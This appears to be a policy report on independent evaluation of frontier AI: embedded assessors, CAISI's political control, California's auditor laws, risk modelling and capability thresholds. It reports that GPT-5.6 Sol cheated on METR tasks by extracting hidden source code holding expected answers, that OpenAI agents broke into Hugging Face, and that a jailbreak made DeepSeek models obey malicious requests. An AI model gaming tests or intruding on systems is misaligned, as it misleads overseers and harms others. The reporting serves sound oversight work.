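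OpenAI also approves in advance which staff Apollo can speak to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. So an employee who wants to warn the assessors about a manager would have to let the company know first.

These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem really able to talk to employees. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the agreements didn't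 meet Altman's commitment.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they had deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Both sides can be right, because the access may be deep enough to answer the questions OpenAI chose but too limited for an assessor to discover that they were the wrong questions.

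OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the accord's signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. In OpenAI's words, they "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". A company could keep that promise with a narrow assessment, so the accord's standard is much easier to meet than Altman's.

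Three former safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed have also said they fear that the company is retreating from embedded assessment. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September statement "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Boise State Public Radio's report doesn't give OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, so it isn't evidence that the company punished anyone for helping assessors. Whatever the reasons, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell an outsider, particularly if they have to tell their employer first.

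### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors. A company that voluntarily invites an assessor can presumably also decline to renew the arrangement, which gives it much the same influence over the assessor as it has over a government evaluator. Apollo's four months at OpenAI, for instance, will end even if Apollo hasn't finished its assessment.

Who pays the assessors also matters. In AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic says it will fund Accenture's work directly because the work is urgent, but that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". In an experiment in India, pooled payment was among the changes that led environmental auditors to report pollution more truthfully. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in their effort over five years.

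Accenture also has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group to help other companies adopt Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. An assessment that frightened those customers could lose Accenture business. In a letter signed on the day of the September announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, asked for stricter separation. They wrote that an assessor should have no other significant business with an AI company and should accept no payment that depends on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the first condition. Its business with Anthropic also seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own requirement, reported by Clubic, that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially.

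Goodfire's position is also ambiguous. The main audience for its work is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compared the work to contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. That refusal suggests independence, but Goodfire might later want to sell itself to OpenAI, which would give it a reason to stay on good terms.

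METR is in a better position because it pays for its own work at Anthropic and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. In August it reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, about seven times CAISI's annual budget. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Those ties could be consistent with METR's statement about its funding, which doesn't mention investors.

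METR's record so far is better evidence of its independence than its social connections are. It criticised Anthropic's survey in March, called the company's evidence inadequate in May, and received much deeper access in October. It then publicly concluded that Anthropic might have missed its own early warning. A reviewer mainly worried about losing access would probably have been gentler. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall verdict of low or very low risk in all of these reviews, and it hasn't yet had to publish a finding that would delay a profitable release.

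Someone other than the company's managers could choose the assessor. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help appoint its board, can request an external review of a risk report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trust had not requested one for the August report and urged it to do so next time. The people under review would then at least not have chosen their reviewer, although the trustees are still part of Anthropic's governance.

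### Federally funded research centres

The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres as outside checkers. These centres depend on the government for their income, and they don't rely on developers' money because their contracts with government sponsors restrict outside work. Under the proposal, by Mingyan Liu, the Defense Department would designate centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute to assess the standards behind Executive Order 14409. The centres also have experience of cybersecurity projects and working relationships with the agencies involved. Liu acknowledges that adding another assessor would take time and money, but thinks both are manageable because the centres already have the facilities and staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

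These centres could tell the NSA that its threshold was badly chosen, which METR could hardly do without seeing the classified details. But they would depend for their work on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They might hesitate to embarrass their sponsor, just as a company's assessor might hesitate to embarrass the company. Their reports would probably also stay classified, so the public would have to trust one part of the government to check another.

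The proposal also has a narrower purpose than embedded assessment. A centre testing a model for hacking ability might never learn how the developer uses the model internally or whether training led it to conceal its reasoning. A government could use both kinds of assessor, with a research centre checking models against the official threshold and METR or Apollo reporting on the company. If the two disagreed, officials would have a good reason to investigate.

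### What a government gains

A government evaluator can learn things from an embedded assessor that would be hard to discover by testing a model for a few weeks. METR found that Anthropic had misdescribed a staff survey and underestimated the pressure on its model's written reasoning. An official who read the same reports without METR's questions might well have repeated both mistakes.

But six people can examine only part of a large AI company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs warned that such a team would spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. He recommended treating the team's findings as pilot results, and thought the real test was whether Anthropic would add assessors as its models improved.

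A government should also avoid counting the same evidence twice, for example by having CAISI run its own tests before it sees METR's conclusion. METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a weakness in its methods could affect the public's view of both companies. This is a reason to have several capable assessors, as Ayres and Braithwaite wanted, though few organisations seem to have the necessary skills.

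Officials could also ask for unredacted reports. Developers have good reason to hide training methods from competitors, but much less reason to hide them from a government that can keep secrets. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise to describe openly the scope, access and other limits of its work. Those descriptions would show officials what to ask about first. The EU's AI Office could then demand the missing records, while American and British officials could only request them.

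## The case that political control is the greater danger

Some people think political control threatens honest assessment more than developers' influence does. A government evaluator answers to politicians, who can replace its director, stop its reports or give its work to another agency. A developer can withhold its next model from the evaluator, but it can't order the evaluator not to report on the last one.

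### Ball's argument for private governance

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues against putting a single government regulator in charge of frontier AI. He draws on public choice economics, which treats a public body as a collection of people with their own interests. He accepts that companies can capture their regulators, but he thinks large technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. He also worries about the many other groups with something to gain.

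Advanced AI threatens the business of schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies, which have some of the most powerful lobbies in American politics. A central regulator would give them all one place to apply pressure, which Ball calls a "legal chokepoint". A professional association could ask for a rule, short of a ban, that a licensed member must review whatever an AI product writes in its field, and call this a safety measure. If eight lobbies each had an independent one-in-ten chance of winning a harmful rule in a given year, at least one would succeed in 57 per cent of years. Ball wants legislatures to settle such conflicts openly instead of leaving them to a supposedly technical agency.

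Ball proposes private bodies that the government would authorise and oversee. A developer could choose to join one, which would certify that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Several bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Ball also prefers them for practical reasons. Government agencies adopt new technology slowly, Congress underfunds even work that both parties support, and companies may not share sensitive data with a body that could pass it to an aggressive regulator.

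His argument applies less directly to an evaluator, which can't write the rules that these lobbies want. The safeguards Ball would encourage include government testing for national-security risks before release, and he notes that the American and British institutes had, by most accounts, hired capable staff. But an evaluator becomes worth influencing once politicians can use its findings to restrict or praise a product. In 2026, the visible pressure on CAISI came from inside the administration rather than from teachers or lawyers.

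### CAISI's year

In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, and replaced him within days. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that a department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Mitchell's sources said Burns was still going through onboarding, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says he had been in the job for four days.

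If the Post's account is right, the White House probably objected to Anthropic rather than to industry experience in general, since Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July. A government could reasonably refuse to let someone who had just left a developer run the body that tests that developer's models. But in this case, CAISI's staff might conclude that their careers depend on which company the president is quarrelling with.

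Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

By then CAISI had also lost much of its ability to communicate publicly. On 11 May, Reuters found that the six-day-old announcement of testing agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded. In June, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited people familiar with the matter as saying that White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed Executive Order 14409. Officials may only have wanted to avoid confusing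 companies just before a policy change.

The same unnamed people said that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials saw the instruction as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluations. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. Her quoted reply neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. A pause for implementation should have been short, but CAISI was still not publishing in November, three months after officials finished the testing framework.

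Also in June, the government imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market. The White House cited security, saying it had learned that an organisation abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. One unnamed source in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) instead emphasised the company's failure to understand the administration's ideological differences with it. Both could have played a part. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, but its evaluation had little influence on a decision that presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders were fighting over.

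In the autumn, the White House moved closer to running CAISI itself. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move there and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. An unnamed White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had himself invited the two men to help manage CAISI.

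AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November, cited two unnamed former officials who said CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about this and instead issued a statement about the new Super Intelligence Force and continued American leadership.

The evidence of political control over CAISI is stronger than any public evidence that developers have captured it. Outsiders can see that CAISI lost two leaders in four months and that a web page disappeared. The explanations mostly come from unnamed people, some of whom probably had a side in the dispute. Nobody has shown publicly that an official changed a test result.

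Politicians who choose which test results to publish can mislead the public without changing any of them. The administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and on 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates".

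The gap on jailbreaks is too large for presentation to explain, and CAISI may well have measured everything correctly. But suppose it made ten comparisons, American models did better in six, and officials released only those six. Every published figure would be accurate, but readers would wrongly believe that American models always do better.

Critics quoted by AP also fear that the White House might mute CAISI's findings in deference to the technology industry. The industry would then get what it wanted through political control, and it would make little sense to ask whether political control or regulatory capture was the greater danger.

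Others told AP that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's experience partly supports this view. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. The institute has continued to publish, and according to Transformer, it has more influence across government than CAISI. So an evaluator can work closely with a government and still speak publicly, if the government wants it to.

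Congress could give CAISI some protection by passing the AI Security and Innovation Act, which Transformer says would write CAISI's role into law and authorise $20 million in funding. That would make CAISI harder to abolish, but the White House didn't need to abolish it to change its director or stop its reports. To prevent a repeat, the law would also have to limit the president's power to dismiss the director, and require CAISI to publish its reports.

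### The security case for secrecy

The administration has a serious reason for keeping some results private. A published evaluation can show an attacker with little time which model to try and what to ask it. Suppose only one of five models can carry out a certain attack. Someone who tries them in random order will find it on the third attempt on average, while someone who has read the evaluation will go straight to it. Hickok (2026) accepts in a critical essay, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, that a classified benchmark also stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can't detect.

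This is a good reason to hide prompts and unrepaired software flaws, but a much weaker one to hide which version officials tested and whether they found a serious problem. Secrecy also protects less once a model is on sale, because attackers can experiment with it themselves. The government has not applied the argument consistently. CAISI's DeepSeek report publicly identified which freely downloadable models would obey malicious requests after a common jailbreak, and the commerce secretary celebrated its release.

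Hickok's main objection is that Executive Order 14409 provides no public account of the assessments made under it. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office (GAO) no role. She adds that nobody could obtain the criteria or the results through a freedom-of-information request. By contrast, officials who approve drugs or check car safety work with some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually examine.

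The GAO can still test products after their release, as it did in spring 2026, but those tests can't show whether the National Security Agency applies its threshold consistently. If officials treated one company's model more harshly than a rival's for political reasons, outsiders would have no record that could reveal it, because the secrecy that protects the public from attackers would also shield officials from public scrutiny.

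On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about what they called its "black-box" process for restricting access to models. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary. CAISI and the NSA could report on models in the same form. The public part would give the model, the version, the dates of testing and the broad conclusion, and the annex would contain the prompts and the flaws. Someone outside the executive branch would have to read both parts to check the public part against the annex.

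### OpenAI's defence of CAISI

Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that companies including OpenAI had talked to administration officials about preserving CAISI's power. OpenAI also published a policy blueprint that called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the centre could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with leading companies.

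Supporters of joint review can read this as praise for a competent evaluator, since CAISI had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. Critics can answer that OpenAI was defending a comfortable evaluator with friendly staff and no power to block a release. OpenAI may also have been comparing CAISI with the security agencies, which were given much of the work by the executive order. Analysts told the Journal that companies might worry about those agencies judging a model risky and slowing its release.

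The lobbying does little to show which of these readings is right. Suppose OpenAI would defend a rigorous evaluator 70 per cent of the time and a lenient one 90 per cent of the time. An outsider who had thought the two equally likely should then lower their estimate of the chance that CAISI is rigorous from 50 per cent to 44 per cent.

It would help much more to know what CAISI found in GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2026. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published document on the model lists several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. The same is true of Anthropic's document on Mythos and Fable. CAISI may have missed these flaws, never looked for them, or reported them privately.

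If CAISI had access comparable to UK AISI's and gave OpenAI an equally damaging list of flaws, OpenAI would be supporting an evaluator that had caused it trouble. If CAISI had the same access but missed the flaws, OpenAI was defending the less demanding evaluator. A shortage of money might explain the failure, but it wouldn't make OpenAI's praise better evidence of CAISI's competence. Officials could show CAISI's findings to the GAO without publishing them.

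### California's auditing laws

California has tried to build up assessors who don't work for a federal agency. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, says in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California is taking the lead because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks.

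SB 813 resembles Ball's proposal. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* names the bill's sponsor as Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper. Under the law, California's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. Each must report every year on its methods, changes in its governance and any funding that bears on its independence.

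AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* sets out the main conditions:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or other interest that could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and may not assess its own earlier work.
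- Someone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the company can't work on it for 12 months.
- The report must describe the results, the audit's limitations, what the company did about any deficiencies, and whether it followed its own safety standards.
- The auditor must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

If the state confirms a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

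Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 offers a modest incentive, because a court hearing a claim that a model caused harm can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. Ball wanted a much stronger incentive, protection from some lawsuits.

The audits are also narrower than CAISI's tests. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its published safety framework without finding out whether its newest model could help someone attack a power station. An earlier version of SB 813, described in an analysis for the California State Assembly, would also have covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard".

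On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, instead of the statute's deadline of 1 January 2028. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether these organisations should work inside developers' offices.

OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared separate Californian rules while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). For someone worried about White House control, separate rules are an advantage, because a president who can silence CAISI has no similar authority over a private auditor registered in California.

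### Auditors competing for business

A private auditor that the developer chooses and pays has the same reason to please the developer as an embedded assessor does. Competition can strengthen that reason, because a developer with a launch date may prefer an auditor who offers a quick pass. AB 1405's rules would probably exclude an auditor with an obvious conflict, such as shares in the company, but not one that hopes for repeat business.

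Having many auditors can make this worse even if all of them are honest. Suppose each of five auditors would reject a certain dangerous model four times out of five. A developer that had to accept a single auditor's verdict would have a 20 per cent chance of passing. If it could try all five in turn, drop each one that rejected the model and publish only a favourable report, its chance would rise to 67 per cent, provided the auditors judged independently. The registry collects details about auditors, such as their qualifications and services. If auditors also had to register each audit when it began, outsiders could notice the abandoned ones.

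Companies have more reason to seek out a lenient certifier when passing an audit brings a larger legal benefit. California's benefit in court is limited, so a company has little reason to shop around, but also little reason to order an audit at all. The protection from lawsuits that Ball proposes would probably attract more companies and make a lenient certifier more valuable to them. He recognises the danger and says his proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, with the government overseeing the private bodies.

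That oversight also gives politicians a way to regain influence. An administration able to remove CAISI's director over his former employer could presumably refuse to authorise a certifier for similar reasons. California's Government Operations Agency answers to the governor, so its choice of verification organisations could become political too.

California could reduce the influence of both developers and politicians by choosing auditors by lot from a qualified pool and paying them from a fixed levy on developers. A company then couldn't choose a lenient auditor, and a governor couldn't send a hostile one to a particular company. Politicians would still decide who qualified for the pool, but before knowing which developer each auditor would examine.

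## Who writes the risk model

Even an auditor chosen at random could repeat the developer's account of the risk if it started from the developer's list of dangers. Nobody can judge risk from a test score without first deciding who might misuse the model, what they could have done without it, and how much extra harm is acceptable. These choices can determine the review's conclusion before anyone runs a test.

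### An invented example

Suppose two groups attempt a certain kind of attack. Novices make 1,000 attempts a year, and a new AI model raises their chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Trained teams make 20 attempts a year, and the model raises their chance from 10 to 30 per cent. All these figures are invented.

| | Attempts a year | Incidents without the model | Incidents with it | Extra incidents |
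|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained teams | 20 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Both groups | 1,020 | 3 | 8 | 5 |

If the limit is two extra incidents a year, the AI model passes under a risk model that counts only novices but fails under one that also counts trained teams. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree on the verdict. The reviewer who counts only novices need not be dishonest, since much of the worry about AI and weapons has concerned people without expertise and it would be easy to forget the trained teams.

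The baseline matters just as much. Suppose the trained teams could already reach 26 per cent with a rival company's product. The new model then adds only 0.8 incidents through the teams and 1.8 in total, so it passes. The comparison is reasonable because withholding the model would prevent only those 1.8 incidents. But if reviewers always compare a new model with the ones already on sale, five successive releases could each add 1.8 incidents and pass, adding nine in total. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's safety framework takes other developers' behaviour into account in this way, under the name "marginal risk".

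### How a risk model is built

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has published one of the more detailed attempts to quantify AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

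The researchers first chose nine scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a means of attack. These ranged from amateurs sending phishing emails to a state's spies stealing secrets. For each scenario, they then estimated the expected loss in a year:

*annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

Because the four factors are multiplied together, the annual loss roughly doubles if AI raises each by 20 per cent. A reviewer who considered only the chance of success would report a rise of 20 per cent.

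Most attacks have several steps. SaferAI took its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 categories, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers. If an attacker has to complete every step, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each step, each estimated assuming the previous step succeeded. If either of two routes will do, the attacker's chances are better. Someone with a 30 per cent chance of getting in by phishing and an independent 20 per cent chance of getting in through a software flaw would succeed 44 per cent of the time by trying both.

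Next, the researchers estimated a baseline, the losses to expect if attackers got no useful help from AI. They used incident data, case studies and expert advice, but good data are scarce because attackers rarely describe their failures and victims often keep quiet. They measured all harm in dollars, although an attack on critical infrastructure can also kill people.

To link test scores to probabilities, they then used two published sets of hacking tests. Cybench has 40 competition-style challenges, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how likely a ransomware gang would be to break into a small company if it had an AI system that could solve every task up to a certain point in the ranking. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence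 that the truth lay between those two values.

The probability therefore comes from an expert's judgment about what the score means. This is a respectable way to estimate the probability of rare events. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert judgment to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. But two groups of experts could reach different probabilities from the same score.

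Finally, a computer combined the estimates. It picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplied the values and repeated the process many times. This produced a spread of possible losses, which lets a reviewer make claims that a regulator can compare with a limit, such as "we are 90 per cent confident that annual damage will exceed $1 billion".

### What SaferAI found

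SaferAI estimated that the AI systems of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was for amateur phishing. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increases across all the scenarios.

The researchers left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, so "seven of nine" is not a finding about cyberattacks in general. They also had no benchmark for social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker), so they based the phishing estimate on tests of other hacking skills. The two falls, in state espionage and in ransomware attacks on large companies, may be partly an artefact. Some estimates assumed that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but they also had narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average.

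Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 sets of estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a product of the AI developer Anthropic, to simulate five experts, and a human expert checked the estimates for implausible values.

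The researchers also had Claude make estimates for the ransomware scenario, to compare its answers with the human experts'. Their probabilities differed by only 6 per cent on average, but Claude's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts' estimate of the rise in total risk was much larger, in some cases more than ten times Claude's. The scenario, tests and formula were the same, so the difference came entirely from who did the estimating.

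Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions, but the figures are still useful because critics can point to the ones they think are wrong. None of the institutions listed on the report is a frontier developer, which shows that outsiders can write a detailed risk model. They still depended partly on developers, since one of the two scores they used to represent current AI was Anthropic's own figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

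### Which losses count

Anterola and colleagues roughly estimated how much extra cybercrime a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview could cause. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treated the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound rather than as their starting point.

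They calculated that to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what they would have if the model were on general sale. This implies that general sale would cause roughly $67 billion of extra harm a year. In their model, extra harm is proportional to the baseline, so with the FBI's figure as the baseline it would be about $2.2 billion, and cutting access to 45 per cent would be enough.

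General sale exceeds the limit on either baseline. If the developer sells only to vetted customers and cuts attackers' access to 10 per cent, the plan fails on the larger baseline, with $6.7 billion in extra harm, but passes on the smaller one, with about $220 million.

Anterola and colleagues are surely right that reported losses understate the real total, since many victims never report anything. Their preferred figure also has problems, because it includes spending on defence and its high end is ten times its low end. They took the $1 billion limit from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, not a year's total. They acknowledge that many of their other inputs are their own assumptions, chosen for illustration.

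### Scoring GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, the way evaluators chose to score one real model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, changed the result more than twentyfold. METR (2026) was trying to measure its "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the result under three scoring rules:

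- Counting the cheating attempts as failures, METR's usual rule, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

If a safety policy had required extra safeguards at 50 hours, the model would have been below the threshold under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. Leaving the attempts out also removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval's upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

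The best rule for scoring cheating depends on the danger being assessed. Someone who wants to know whether AI could replace research engineers should probably count cheating as failure, because a stolen answer doesn't show that the model could do the work. Someone worried about hacking has more reason to count it as success, since breaking into a test's hidden files is a form of hacking. An evaluator has no good way to choose between these rules without first writing down a risk model.

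METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, relying partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on other test scores from OpenAI. The conclusion may well be correct, but without a robust measurement of its own, METR was judging the model by OpenAI's threshold and partly on OpenAI's scores. METR did publish all three figures, which let readers see how much they depended on the scoring rule.

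### Where thresholds come from

Developers still write most of the thresholds. The table draws partly on Anterola and colleagues' comparison of company policies as they stood in July 2026.

| Source | Who sets the threshold | Threshold for cyberattacks | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 | Anthropic | None | The policy |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | OpenAI | "High" and "Critical", based on what a model can do | The wording, and whatever OpenAI publishes about its tests |
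| EU Code of Practice | Each developer, for areas of risk that the Code lists | The developer's own | Summaries, where necessary |
| NSA benchmark | The NSA's director | Classified | Nothing about its level |

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy said that AI could pose serious cyber risks but that the right threshold wasn't yet clear. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. Two months later, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale, largely because of its cybersecurity capabilities. A company can evidently be cautious without a written threshold, but outsiders then have no rule to hold it to.

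Even two published thresholds can be hard to compare. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm the model would add compared with a world without generative AI. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, perhaps because the attackers most likely to use it were already highly skilled.

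A threshold that a developer writes can produce a result the developer would rather avoid. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed that the company's unreleased model Astra might have reached "Critical", a threshold OpenAI had set itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this two weeks later and accepted that the model needed stronger safeguards.

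OpenAI also controlled every stage of that judgment, and it was changing the rules at the time. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was revising the framework after Astra came close to the threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes two checks on the company's decisions about risk, neither of them independent of OpenAI. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

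OpenAI wants to help set thresholds for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. They would base the limits on several evaluations, above all perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI published its own models' scores to help establish a common measure, but the scores come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning.

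Such limits would also bind OpenAI, and someone has to make the first proposal. But a government that adopted this measure without checking it would be judging every developer's models with a tool that only one developer fully understands.

The NSA's threshold is the clearest exception to developers' control, but secrecy creates a different problem. A company can't correct a mistake in a benchmark it hasn't seen, and Hickok points out that even the people who build a model may not learn its score if they lack security clearance.

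### What governments have published

It is unclear whether any government has published a complete risk model that differs from the developers'. Executive Order 14409 doesn't contain one. The published American and British tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Mythos Preview measured what the models could do but did not estimate how much harm would follow.

Governments have written parts of a risk model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These laws set how severe the outcome must be, but the developer still has to work out who might cause it, how, and how likely they are to succeed. The EU Code specifies the areas of risk and also leaves the calculations to the company. The NSA may have a full model that contradicts the developers'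 on important points, but the public can't know.

### What a cyber-only benchmark omits

The White House order's benchmark covers only one of the eight kinds of risk from general-purpose AI that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. The others include biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, and loss of human control over AI systems. Testing for some of them before release, such as the effects on jobs, would make little sense, but a pre-release test should clearly cover weapons and loss of control.

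A hacking benchmark can't fully cover the risk of loss of control, even when the loss of control involves hacking. It could have shown that OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face, but not that they would do so without being asked.

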